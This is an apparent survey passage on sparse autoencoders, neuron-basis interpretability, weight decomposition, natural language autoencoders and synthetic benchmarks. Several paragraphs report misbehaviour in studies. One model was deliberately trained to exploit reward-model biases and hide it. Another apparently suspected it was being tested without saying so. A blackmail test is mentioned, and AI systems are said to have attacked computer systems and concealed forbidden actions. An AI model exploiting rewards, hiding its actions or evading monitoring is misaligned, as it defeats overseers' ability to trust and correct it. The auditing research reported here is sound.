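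Pooling several runs can make a dictionary more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues merged the latents of independently trained autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 most reproducible ones. After brief further training, the merged dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary autoencoder. The further training also made some latents less reproducible again, so the unstable directions seem to help somewhat with reconstruction.

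Autoencoders can also learn different latents when they are trained on too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared BatchTopK autoencoders trained on small samples of Gemma 2 2B activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a latent as shared only if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction paired it with the same latent, with both cosines above 0.7. The share of latents that met this criterion was 2 per cent after 5 million tokens, 17 per cent after 25 million and 29 per cent after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the full run after 5 million tokens, so a good loss doesn't show that the latents have settled. Scaling up therefore requires more data as well as greater width.

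### When two latents count as the same

All these percentages depend on the definition of a match. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three definitions: similar decoder directions, similar firing patterns, and similar effects on the model's output when each latent is removed. The paper proves that two latents can have identical directions but never fire together, or perpendicular directions but always fire together, even when both autoencoders reconstruct every activation perfectly.

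They propose a graded answer instead of a yes or no. Each latent gets a weight equal to its energy, which is its average squared strength, and an algorithm called optimal transport spreads that weight over similar latents in the other dictionary. In one small model, two latents from different runs both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". The algorithm sent 99 per cent of the first latent's weight to the second, but this made up only 55 per cent of the second latent's weight. One-to-one matching would have paired them without showing this difference.

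Across three language models and two widths, Suvorikova and colleagues found that the weakest latents, which together held about 10 per cent of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the difference between dictionaries trained with different seeds. The strongest latents, which held half of the energy, accounted for 16 to 29 per cent. As in GPT-2, much of the instability is therefore in latents that contribute little to the reconstructed activation.

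The choice of definition also limits what we can conclude from latents persisting across widths. Suppose a dog latent in a wider dictionary keeps its direction but no longer fires on labradors. Its cosine with the old dog latent is still 1, so it passes a test of directions. A test of firing patterns is only slightly stricter. If the lost inputs held a share $\varphi$ of the old latent's energy, and the latent is otherwise unchanged, the similarity of the two patterns is $\sqrt{1 - \varphi}$, which stays above 0.7 until the latent has lost about half of its energy. The 70 per cent of latents that persisted in the work of Peng and colleagues could therefore include many with gaps, and only their tests on labelled words, cities and species could have revealed those gaps.

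## The case for not learning a dictionary of activations

Every design so far trains a second network to imitate the model, so a fault may lie in the model or only in the imitation. Good test scores don't show which. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Some researchers have concluded that learning a dictionary is itself the mistake, and would rather study the model's own neurons, decompose its weights, or train a language model to describe activations in words.

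### The model's own neurons

The neurons in question sit in the MLP, a sublayer found in every layer of a language model. In many current models, a neuron takes two dot products with the incoming activation $x$, passes one through SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and multiplies the results:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x).$$

The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the activation passed to later layers, where $w$ is a fixed vector. A neuron therefore resembles a latent, with $g$ and $u$ as its encoder and $w$ as its decoder direction, but the model learned all three during its own training. Since $a$ can be negative, a neuron can also add a negative multiple of $w$, and researchers often treat the two signs, or poles, as separate units.

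Bricken and colleagues turned to autoencoders because the neurons in their small model looked uninterpretable. The median neuron scored 0 on their interpretability scale of 0 to 14. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread such evidence. In 2019 he had helped find the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, a car detector in an image model seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks the car feature was never hidden in the dog neurons, because no later neuron recovers it from their combined activity.

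Cammarata's main evidence comes from InceptionV1, the model that contained that circuit. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. He retrained it with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. He attributes the original model's uninterpretable neurons to an architecture that overloaded the late layers, and to weak tools.

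For language models, Cammarata offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. About 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and he could not yet explain 2 to 4 per cent. "One main job" is a generous category. It includes a neuron that began as a detector for the letters "iy" and grew to cover "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. He treats this as one job with an offshoot, and notes that the percentages depend on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing.

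### Three tests on one model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts, so a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons.

Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations to zero on every pass raised the model's loss on text by only 2.9 per cent, so the model seems to rely mostly on strong activations.

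Next they asked whether a neuron plays the same role each time it fires strongly. They traced which earlier components drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped the firings into "modes" based on these circuits. Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effect far outweighed the others'. The usual test of whether a unit has one meaning looks only at the texts that activate it, not at these circuits.

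AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. A judge model given only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong firings token by token, well enough to undo 73 per cent of the repairable damage from deleting the neuron. Text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

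The 95 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to tell apart from text that activates the neuron. If a neuron fires on one passage in a thousand, and the judge is as likely to accept a wrong passage as to reject a right one, fewer than 2 per cent of the passages it picks from a whole corpus would activate the neuron. The simulation is the stronger result because it measures the effect on the model.

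The sparsity figure of 7.8 per cent leaves out some active neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which runs on every token, untouched. When its neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12 per cent.

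The same post extends the measurement to 23 open models, fixing the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and finding how many neurons each model needs. Larger models need a smaller share but a larger number:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
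| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, while many of the autoencoders described above have an L0 between 40 and 100. The counts aren't equivalent, because an autoencoder's reconstructed activations can damage the model's predictions by more than 2.9 per cent. But as models grow, there will be more to read for anyone trying to read everything a model does on one token.

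Neurons compare better with sparse autoencoders when the goal is only to trace circuits, the sets of units behind a particular behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly and found them equally sparse. It then traced circuits through neurons using gradients, without a trained dictionary. A circuit can be small even when preserving all of the model's predictions takes hundreds of thousands of neurons.

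Neurons may also look better on ordinary text than on other inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for the same tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, since interpretability is supposed to explain unexpected behaviour. An older paper, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, reports that principal components explained AlexNet, an early image classifier, more completely and clearly than its neurons did. Cammarata's argument about old architectures might account for that result, but it doesn't predict which architectures will turn out clean.

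### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study a neuron's output instead of the text that makes it fire. They put the output vector $w$ into words with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens uses Jacobians, tables of how much each later number in the network changes when an earlier one changes slightly. It averages them over many token positions into one linear map per layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). This map turns a direction into the words that the direction makes the model more likely to output. Some positions add a lot of noise to the average, so the readings are imperfect.

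Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. A neuron can fire on unrelated text and still add the same concept each time. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It appears to have two meanings only if it is interpreted by its inputs rather than its output.

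The 1 per cent figure doesn't refute the older finding, because it measures what the neuron outputs, while the older finding measures what activates it. Someone could use this neuron to steer the model towards "John", but using it to detect Bible passages would also pick up text about password crackers. The lens translates a vector into words, so it could also miss a second concept that has no word of its own.

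The results weakened two more objections to neurons. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so the same concept need not be identified again at each layer. Facts were spread over many neurons, since the researchers usually had to change many of them before the model got a fact wrong, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

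In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for practical tasks by their descriptions and J-lens readings, without any labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

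### Whether neurons have the same faults

A neuron can split when someone trains a wider model, but not when a researcher picks a wider dictionary. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in large versions neurons for specific cars replaced it. He regards this as the model learning finer distinctions. A user who wants a detector for cars in general still has to combine the specific neurons, although these are units the model itself uses.

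The reward for absorption disappears, at least in the form that Chanin and colleagues proved, because ordinary language model training doesn't penalize two neurons for firing together. A "dog" neuron may still fail to fire on labradors, since the model may predict text equally well if another neuron supplies the dog information there. The first-letter test could check for this with little change.

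Density is harder to define for neurons because SiLU rarely outputs exactly zero, so whether a neuron is dense depends on the cut-off for calling it active. Choosing the cut-off by its effect on the loss makes sense for the model as a whole, but we can learn little from it about any one neuron.

### Decomposing the weights

Neurons might still be the wrong units, and a different objection to dictionaries is a reason to decompose the weights instead. Suppose a model's activation for "elephant" is the sum of directions for "large", "grey" and "has a trunk". Some later circuits read one attribute, and others read the elephant as a whole, along the summed direction. A dictionary can rebuild the activation from three attribute latents or from one elephant latent. It can't fire all four at full strength, because that would rebuild the activation twice, yet the model uses all four concepts. On this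 argument, the concepts a model uses need not add up to its activations, so any method that makes them add up will have to suppress some, and absorption isn't simply the result of a bad penalty.

Parameter decomposition, which Shi and colleagues count as one of four families of methods for recovering concepts, requires the parts to add up to the weights instead. The attribution-based version of 2025 splits a network's weights into components. It uses gradients to estimate which components matter on an input, runs the network with only those, and penalises complicated components. Gradient estimates can mislead, so stochastic parameter decomposition, from later that year, replaced them with random deletion. In outline, it writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces $u_i v_i^\top$, each of which reads one direction $v_i$ and writes one direction $u_i$, and minimises

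$$\Big\lVert W - \sum_i u_i v_i^\top \Big\rVert^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[D(y,\, y_m)\big] \;+\; \beta \sum_i g_i(x)^q .$$

Here $g_i(x)$ is the predicted importance of piece $i$ on input $x$, between 0 and 1, and $q$ is a positive constant. The first term makes the pieces add up to the original weights. The middle term compares the model's output $y$ with $y_m$, its output after each piece has been multiplied by a random number between $g_i(x)$ and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount. The loss is therefore low only if the pieces predicted to be unimportant make no difference to the output.

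A small calculation shows that absorption can survive this. Let $W$ read "dog" along $p$ and write $a$, and read "labrador" along $c$ and write $b$, with $p$ and $c$ perpendicular unit vectors as before. Then $W = ap^\top + bc^\top$, and at least two pairs of pieces add up to it:

| Pieces | Needed on a dog of another breed, $p$ | Needed on a labrador, $p + c$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a\,p^\top$ and $b\,c^\top$ | the first | both |
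| $a\,(p - c)^\top$ and $(a + b)\,c^\top$ | the first | the second |

In the second row, the dog piece computes $a(1 - 1) = 0$ on a labrador, so it is inactive, like an absorbed latent. Deleting it there changes nothing, so the importance penalty on a labrador falls from 2 to 1. This reduction again requires that labradors never occur without dogs.

Endless splitting is less of a danger. Suppose each of $N$ inputs has its own piece, and no other piece contributes anything on that input. Each $v_i$ must be perpendicular to all the inputs except its own, which is possible only if the inputs are linearly independent. An $n$-dimensional space holds at most $n$ such inputs, whereas an autoencoder of unlimited width can have a latent for every ray in the data. Later layers may be insensitive to small errors, which would loosen this limit but not remove it.

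There is also no reason for opposite pairs to form, because $v_i \cdot x$ can be negative, so a single piece can handle both ends of a scale. A piece that the model needs on every token has high importance on every token, and the method incurs a penalty for it.

Researchers tested both 2025 methods on toy networks with known mechanisms and applied an extension of the stochastic version to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, far fewer than the largest models on which laboratories have trained autoencoders. A newer method from Goodfire, VPD, also decomposes a language model's weights. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) notes that VPD found fewer live pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons. She takes this as evidence that models compress concepts in the activations passed between layers but not in the neurons, where interference would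 add too much noise. The low count is also consistent with the limit on splitting. However, the comparison is with neurons, not latents, and a method that merged unrelated mechanisms would also produce a low count.

### Describing an activation in words

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of latent strengths with a paragraph of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word in its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one under study, reads the description and predicts the activation. Both learn from the squared error

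$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h),$$

where $h$ is the activation scaled to length 1, $z$ the description, AV the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through a choice of words. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones that led to a smaller error more likely. When training started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries of text snippets. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries in response to a prompt asking what a language model would be thinking about at that point in the text. This first stage gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

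The reconstruction error can be low even if the descriptions are inaccurate when read as ordinary English. The two parts could use a private code, which a penalty for drifting from the starting model is meant to discourage. To check for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

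The descriptions led to at least one discovery that the researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible hint in the prompt. This suggested that in some training examples, somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. The researchers then found such examples.

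### An audit with and without latents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the method directly with a sparse autoencoder. They tested both on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately corrupted. It was first trained on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model then learned to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to identify both the model's odd behaviors and their cause.

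Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the cause without access to the training data. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any configuration. Its latents revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. Both tools were trained on general text that did not include the invented documents.

The comparison somewhat favored the verbalizer, which began as a copy of the corrupted model and so already contained what that model had learned from the documents. Its descriptions might have come from this knowledge rather than from the activation. But autoencoders trained at a later layer, with the same starting knowledge, described individual biases and never the general idea, so the choice of activation clearly mattered. The descriptions helped agents identify the cause, but did not help them find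 significantly more habits. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, plain search did well and the descriptions added nothing.

### Omitted and invented content

Splitting and dense latents are not defined here, because there is no fixed list of units. The verbalizer can write "dog" in one description and "labrador" in the next. But something like absorption can return. A reconstructor that reads "labrador" can infer "dog", and descriptions are limited to about 500 tokens, so training gives the verbalizer little reason to write both. A text search for "dog" would then miss descriptions that mention only "labrador". A language model could do the search and infer "dog" from "labrador", but a latent that fails to fire on labradors can't make that inference.

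The new fault is that the verbalizer invents details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting true claims generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether a single claim was true. More training did not reduce the rate of false claims. Researchers can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model believes, which are usually the ones they care about.

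For such claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied on indirect tests. Descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model's output never mentioned the suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4 per cent (two of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic never raised the rate. These results support comparisons between conditions, but not the absolute numbers. On a test in which the model could resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's own output did.

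The method is also limited by the compute it needs. Joint training for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider longer transcripts impractical. A sparse autoencoder needs one matrix multiplication per token to compute its scores, and it doesn't write text that could include invented details. A description of one activation also doesn't explain how the model computed it. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* (Hao) proposes training the reconstructor to predict a later layer's output, much as a transcoder does, so that the text would describe the computation between the two layers.

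### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which did the most to popularise sparse autoencoders, no longer puts full decomposition first. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had long aimed to break models into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

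One reason he gives is that people may soon learn less from reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so tools that inspect activations directly have become more urgent. A second reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour, because attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

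These reasons concern urgency and don't depend on splitting or absorption. Even a perfect dictionary would come too late if it took five years to arrive. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move that Google DeepMind's team had made a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Latents still have uses after this change. When Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator that returned 492 and reported the correct 491, descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed this with a graph of sparse autoencoder latents, in which a latent for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

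## Whether new designs recover known concepts in synthetic data

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model represents, so tests on real models can only measure indirect signs of failure, such as absorption on a spelling task. With synthetic data, researchers choose the concepts, their directions and how often they occur. They compute activations from these, train an autoencoder on the activations alone, and compare each latent with the concept it should match.

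Tests on synthetic data have to assume in advance whether concepts are single directions or shapes that span several dimensions, which is the main dispute. Most of these tests build activations as weighted sums of single directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead built theirs from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, so the correct dictionary has a small group of latents for each shape. Neither kind of data can show which structure a language model contains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore treat such a test as a lower bound. A design that fails when every concept is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that passes may still fail there.

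### A benchmark with 16,384 concepts

Earlier synthetic tests were mostly small, and each paper built its own. SynthSAEBench is a shared test with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. It generates each activation in four steps:

1. Draw a random number for each concept, with some correlation between concepts, and mark the concept as present if its number exceeds a threshold. The threshold sets how often the concept occurs.
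2. Remove every child whose parent is absent. If several children of one parent remain, keep one at random.
3. Give each remaining concept a positive strength, and make a child stronger when its parent is stronger.
4. Multiply each concept's direction by its strength, and add up the results and a fixed offset.

Two thirds of the concepts belong to 128 trees, each with four children per parent and three generations below the root. Target frequencies run from 40 per cent of inputs for the most common concept to 0.05 per cent for the rarest, and an average input contains 34 concepts. The cosine between a concept's direction and its nearest neighbour's averages about 0.15. The researchers estimate that a billion concepts would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

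The recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 latents, because language models presumably contain more concepts than any dictionary has latents. At best, it can represent the most common quarter of the concepts in the synthetic data. Chanin (2026) explains in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that this cut-off falls within the lowest generation of the trees. Of the 2,048 parent concepts just above that generation, 1,696 would have a latent while none of their children would.

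### One score for directions, another for firing

The direction score is called the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. It pairs each latent with a different concept so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall, then averages their cosines, ignoring sign:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}} \lvert w_i \cdot d_j \rvert,$$

where $w_i$ is a concept's direction and $d_j$ a latent's. The firing score is F1. It treats each latent as a detector for the concept with the most similar direction, and averages the results over all latents.

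Researchers need to score both a latent's direction and its firing, because a latent can have the right direction and still never fire for its concept. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, examined latents whose cosine with a known concept was at least 0.90. In a well-trained autoencoder, 9 per cent of them never fired when the concept was present. In a degraded one, 77 per cent never fired, including some with a cosine of almost exactly 1.

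Neither score measures absorption directly. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of tokens mention a dog and 1 per cent a labrador. If absorption is complete, the dog latent has the right direction but fires on only nine in ten dog tokens, for an F1 of 0.95. The joint latent has a cosine of 0.71 with "labrador" and fires on all labrador tokens and no others, for an F1 of 1. The averages are an MCC of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.97, so F1 can be high despite absorption when the child is much rarer than its parent.

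### Better latents, worse reconstruction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on 200 million samples each, with L0 between 15 and 45. Matryoshka had the best latents by both scores, with a peak F1 of about 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78, but it reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor latents. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell between these two and performed almost equally. The ordinary L1 autoencoder did poorly on every measure in a version of the data with deeper trees. But it had the best MCC of the five designs when the researchers made concept strengths vary widely, and they don't know why.

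Chanin later retrained the same five designs with the recommended settings and got MCC values from 0.56 to 0.79. As L0 rose, MCC rose slightly or levelled off, but F1 fell for every design except Matryoshka, whose F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 30. A latent that fires too often is a worse detector, but its direction can still be right. Choosing L0 by F1 will therefore give a lower value than choosing it by MCC.

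Plain probes trained on the 4,096 most common concepts reached an F1 of 0.974, so a linear encoder could have read the information. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders and their training, rather than the linear representation hypothesis. The result shows that autoencoders fail even when the hypothesis holds, but it can't show that the hypothesis holds in language models.

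A dictionary this narrow cannot reach an MCC of 1. In the blog post *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* (2026), Chanin reports that a decoder trained on the concepts' true strengths, as if the encoder were perfect, still reached an MCC of only about 0.87. Hedging explains why. Suppose a parent concept $p$ has a latent but its four children do not. Whenever the parent is present, exactly one child is too, at the same strength, and each child appears equally often. The direction with the lowest error is then $p + \tfrac14(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4)$, which has a cosine of only 0.89 with $p$.

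In the same post, Chanin reports letting Claude Opus 4.6 modify the Matryoshka design with little supervision. In about two days, Claude raised F1 to 0.97 and MCC to 0.84. Among other changes, it started training with more active latents and gradually reduced them, and it added a step that corrects the encoder's strengths once using the remaining error. In a comment, Bussmann reported an F1 of 0.989 from another method, which silences any active latent that isn't needed for reconstruction. Chanin suspects that much of the gain is specific to this one synthetic model, and the correction step failed on language models at the setting that had worked best on the synthetic one. A high F1 on SynthSAEBench is therefore weaker evidence for a design than it was when the benchmark came out.

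### Encoders that take several steps

Matching pursuit did much worse here than on the tree of 20 concepts that Costa and colleagues used to support it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso traced the difference to superposition. When they put the same concepts into fewer dimensions, so that directions overlapped more, the other designs reconstructed less of the variation, but matching pursuit reconstructed more, even as its MCC and F1 fell. Because it chooses directions greedily, it can use accidental overlaps between unrelated directions to improve its reconstruction.

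An encoder with several steps can avoid this failure. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a procedure that keeps revising its estimates. If one latent already explains part of the activation, overlapping latents become less likely to be active, and later steps can reverse an early choice. The paper also proves that when two concepts' directions overlap but are not parallel, no function of a single linear reading gives the correct probability that a concept is present.

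They also change the dictionary's update rule. In ordinary training, the direction for a rare concept improves slowly because few examples contain the concept. Their update compensates for frequency, so that the directions for rare and common concepts improve at the same rate near the solution. On synthetic data, including SynthSAEBench, the method recovered directions better than BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka and detected rare concepts with few errors. Its advantage grew as superposition increased, a condition under which matching pursuit had done worse.

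### Three of four designs miss most concepts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on simpler data. The data had 3,200 independent concepts in 100 dimensions, with no hierarchy and about 20 concepts present in each input. The autoencoders' settings matched the data, with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three concepts had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When concept frequencies ranged from about 6 per cent of inputs down to three in a million, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the concepts, and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly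 all of them common.

The score counts rare and common concepts equally, so 7 to 9 per cent sounds worse than it is. With these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of concepts account for about 55 per cent of occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent.

The data were also unusually hard to decode because the concepts interfered with each other. Relative to a concept's strength, interference is typically about the square root of the number of concepts present divided by the number of dimensions, which is $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$ for these data. With 3,200 candidates, an encoder that kept the 20 largest readings would identify only about 7 of the 20 concepts, even if it knew every direction. On SynthSAEBench the interference is about 0.21, and the same kind of encoder would identify about 31 of 34 concepts if all concepts were equally common and strong.

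So TopK's near-perfect recovery concerns directions only, and its latents must often have fired on the wrong inputs. The calculation also fits the finding of *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that full recovery generally fails unless concepts are extremely sparse. Differences in interference may explain some of the disagreement between synthetic tests:

| Data | Dimensions | Concepts | Present on an input | Interference | Result |
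|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 768 | 1,000 | about 10 | 0.11 | TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka each recover 84 to 85% |
| SynthSAEBench | 768 | 16,384 | 34 | 0.21 | Best MCC 0.78 |
| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | up to 8 | 0.35 | L1 autoencoders recover under 4% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 20 | 0.45 | TopK recovers 43 or 99.9%, the others under 10% |

The last column allows only a rough comparison because the criteria for recovery differ. But TopK and BatchTopK performed equally well under the weakest interference and differed widely under the strongest.

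### Opposite rankings on the same benchmark

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. Their recovery score is the cosine between a true concept and its most similar latent, averaged over concepts:

| Design | Explained variance, $k = 20$ | Recovery, $k = 20$ | Explained variance, $k = 100$ | Recovery, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
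| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but it comes last here. TopK's lead doesn't contradict their results, because they didn't test it.

L0 can't be the whole explanation, because Matryoshka also comes last at $k = 20$, which is within the range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested. They found that Matryoshka has dead latents at low L0, and they reduced the number with an extra loss term that trains the dead latents at each level on that level's error. Korznikov and colleagues don't mention such a term. If they didn't use one, that could have hurt Matryoshka at $k = 20$, but it is less likely to explain the result at $k = 100$.

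Width and the choice of score are more promising explanations. Korznikov and colleagues don't state the width or the training length for this run, but they can't have both used 4,096 latents and averaged over all 16,384 concepts. Each latent would then have to serve four concepts. Its cosine with each would be at most 0.5 if the four were perpendicular and 0.60 if they all overlapped by 0.15, far below TopK's 0.825. So either the dictionary was wider, or the average covered only some of the concepts or was taken over latents rather than concepts.

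For their own synthetic data, they used a dictionary with as many latents as there were concepts. If they did the same here, three quarters of the score comes from rare concepts that a dictionary of 4,096 latents has no room for. Matryoshka trains its smallest dictionaries to cover common, general concepts, so it might do well when the score includes only common concepts and badly when most of the score comes from rare ones. This is a guess, and the two papers don't give enough information to check it. Someone could settle this by training TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka at both widths, with and without the extra loss term, and computing every score for each. Until then, Matryoshka's lead is established only for narrow dictionaries trained with one recipe, since Chanin used that recipe too.

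TopK's lead is also unexplained. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. They also call the lead an artifact of their simplified data, because TopK had no similar advantage over partly random autoencoders on a real model. But TopK also led on SynthSAEBench, where concepts are correlated and form trees. The number of concepts varies between inputs in both datasets, which should favour BatchTopK.

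### Evidence for each change of design

The evidence for protecting parent latents comes from synthetic data that favor this approach. In SynthSAEBench, a child is never more common than its parent, which suits Matryoshka's nested dictionaries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the overlap, correlations, frequencies, strengths and tree depth, but kept the trees in every variant. Matryoshka did no better than BatchTopK on the two datasets without parents and children, from Tang and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues. Its benefit therefore probably depends on how much hierarchy a language model contains.

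Other designs were also tested on data that suited them. Block-sparse featurizers did well on shapes that each filled a small subspace, which is the structure their loss assumes. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) presents an algorithm with a proof of recovery, and the algorithm found nearly all of 4,096 concepts in 128 dimensions. However, each input was the sum of just three independent concepts with random directions, so the test left out hierarchy and correlation, which can make recovery harder. Such results confirm that a method works when its assumptions hold, but the matching pursuit results show that performance can change a lot when someone else builds the data.

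A good L0 seems to be necessary but not sufficient for recovering known concepts. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's five-concept experiment, the correct L0 was enough for exact recovery. With 3,200 concepts and much more interference, three designs failed at the correct L0. On SynthSAEBench, setting $k$ to 100, about three times the true number, gave better directions than setting it too low.

In Plascencia's experiments, widening the dictionary improved results more than any other change. With 256 true concepts, doubling the width from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of matched concepts from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent. It also produced the only cases of splitting, in 5 of 20 runs. This gives some support to scaling up, but it is little evidence about endless splitting, because testing for that would require dictionaries with many times more latents than there are concepts.

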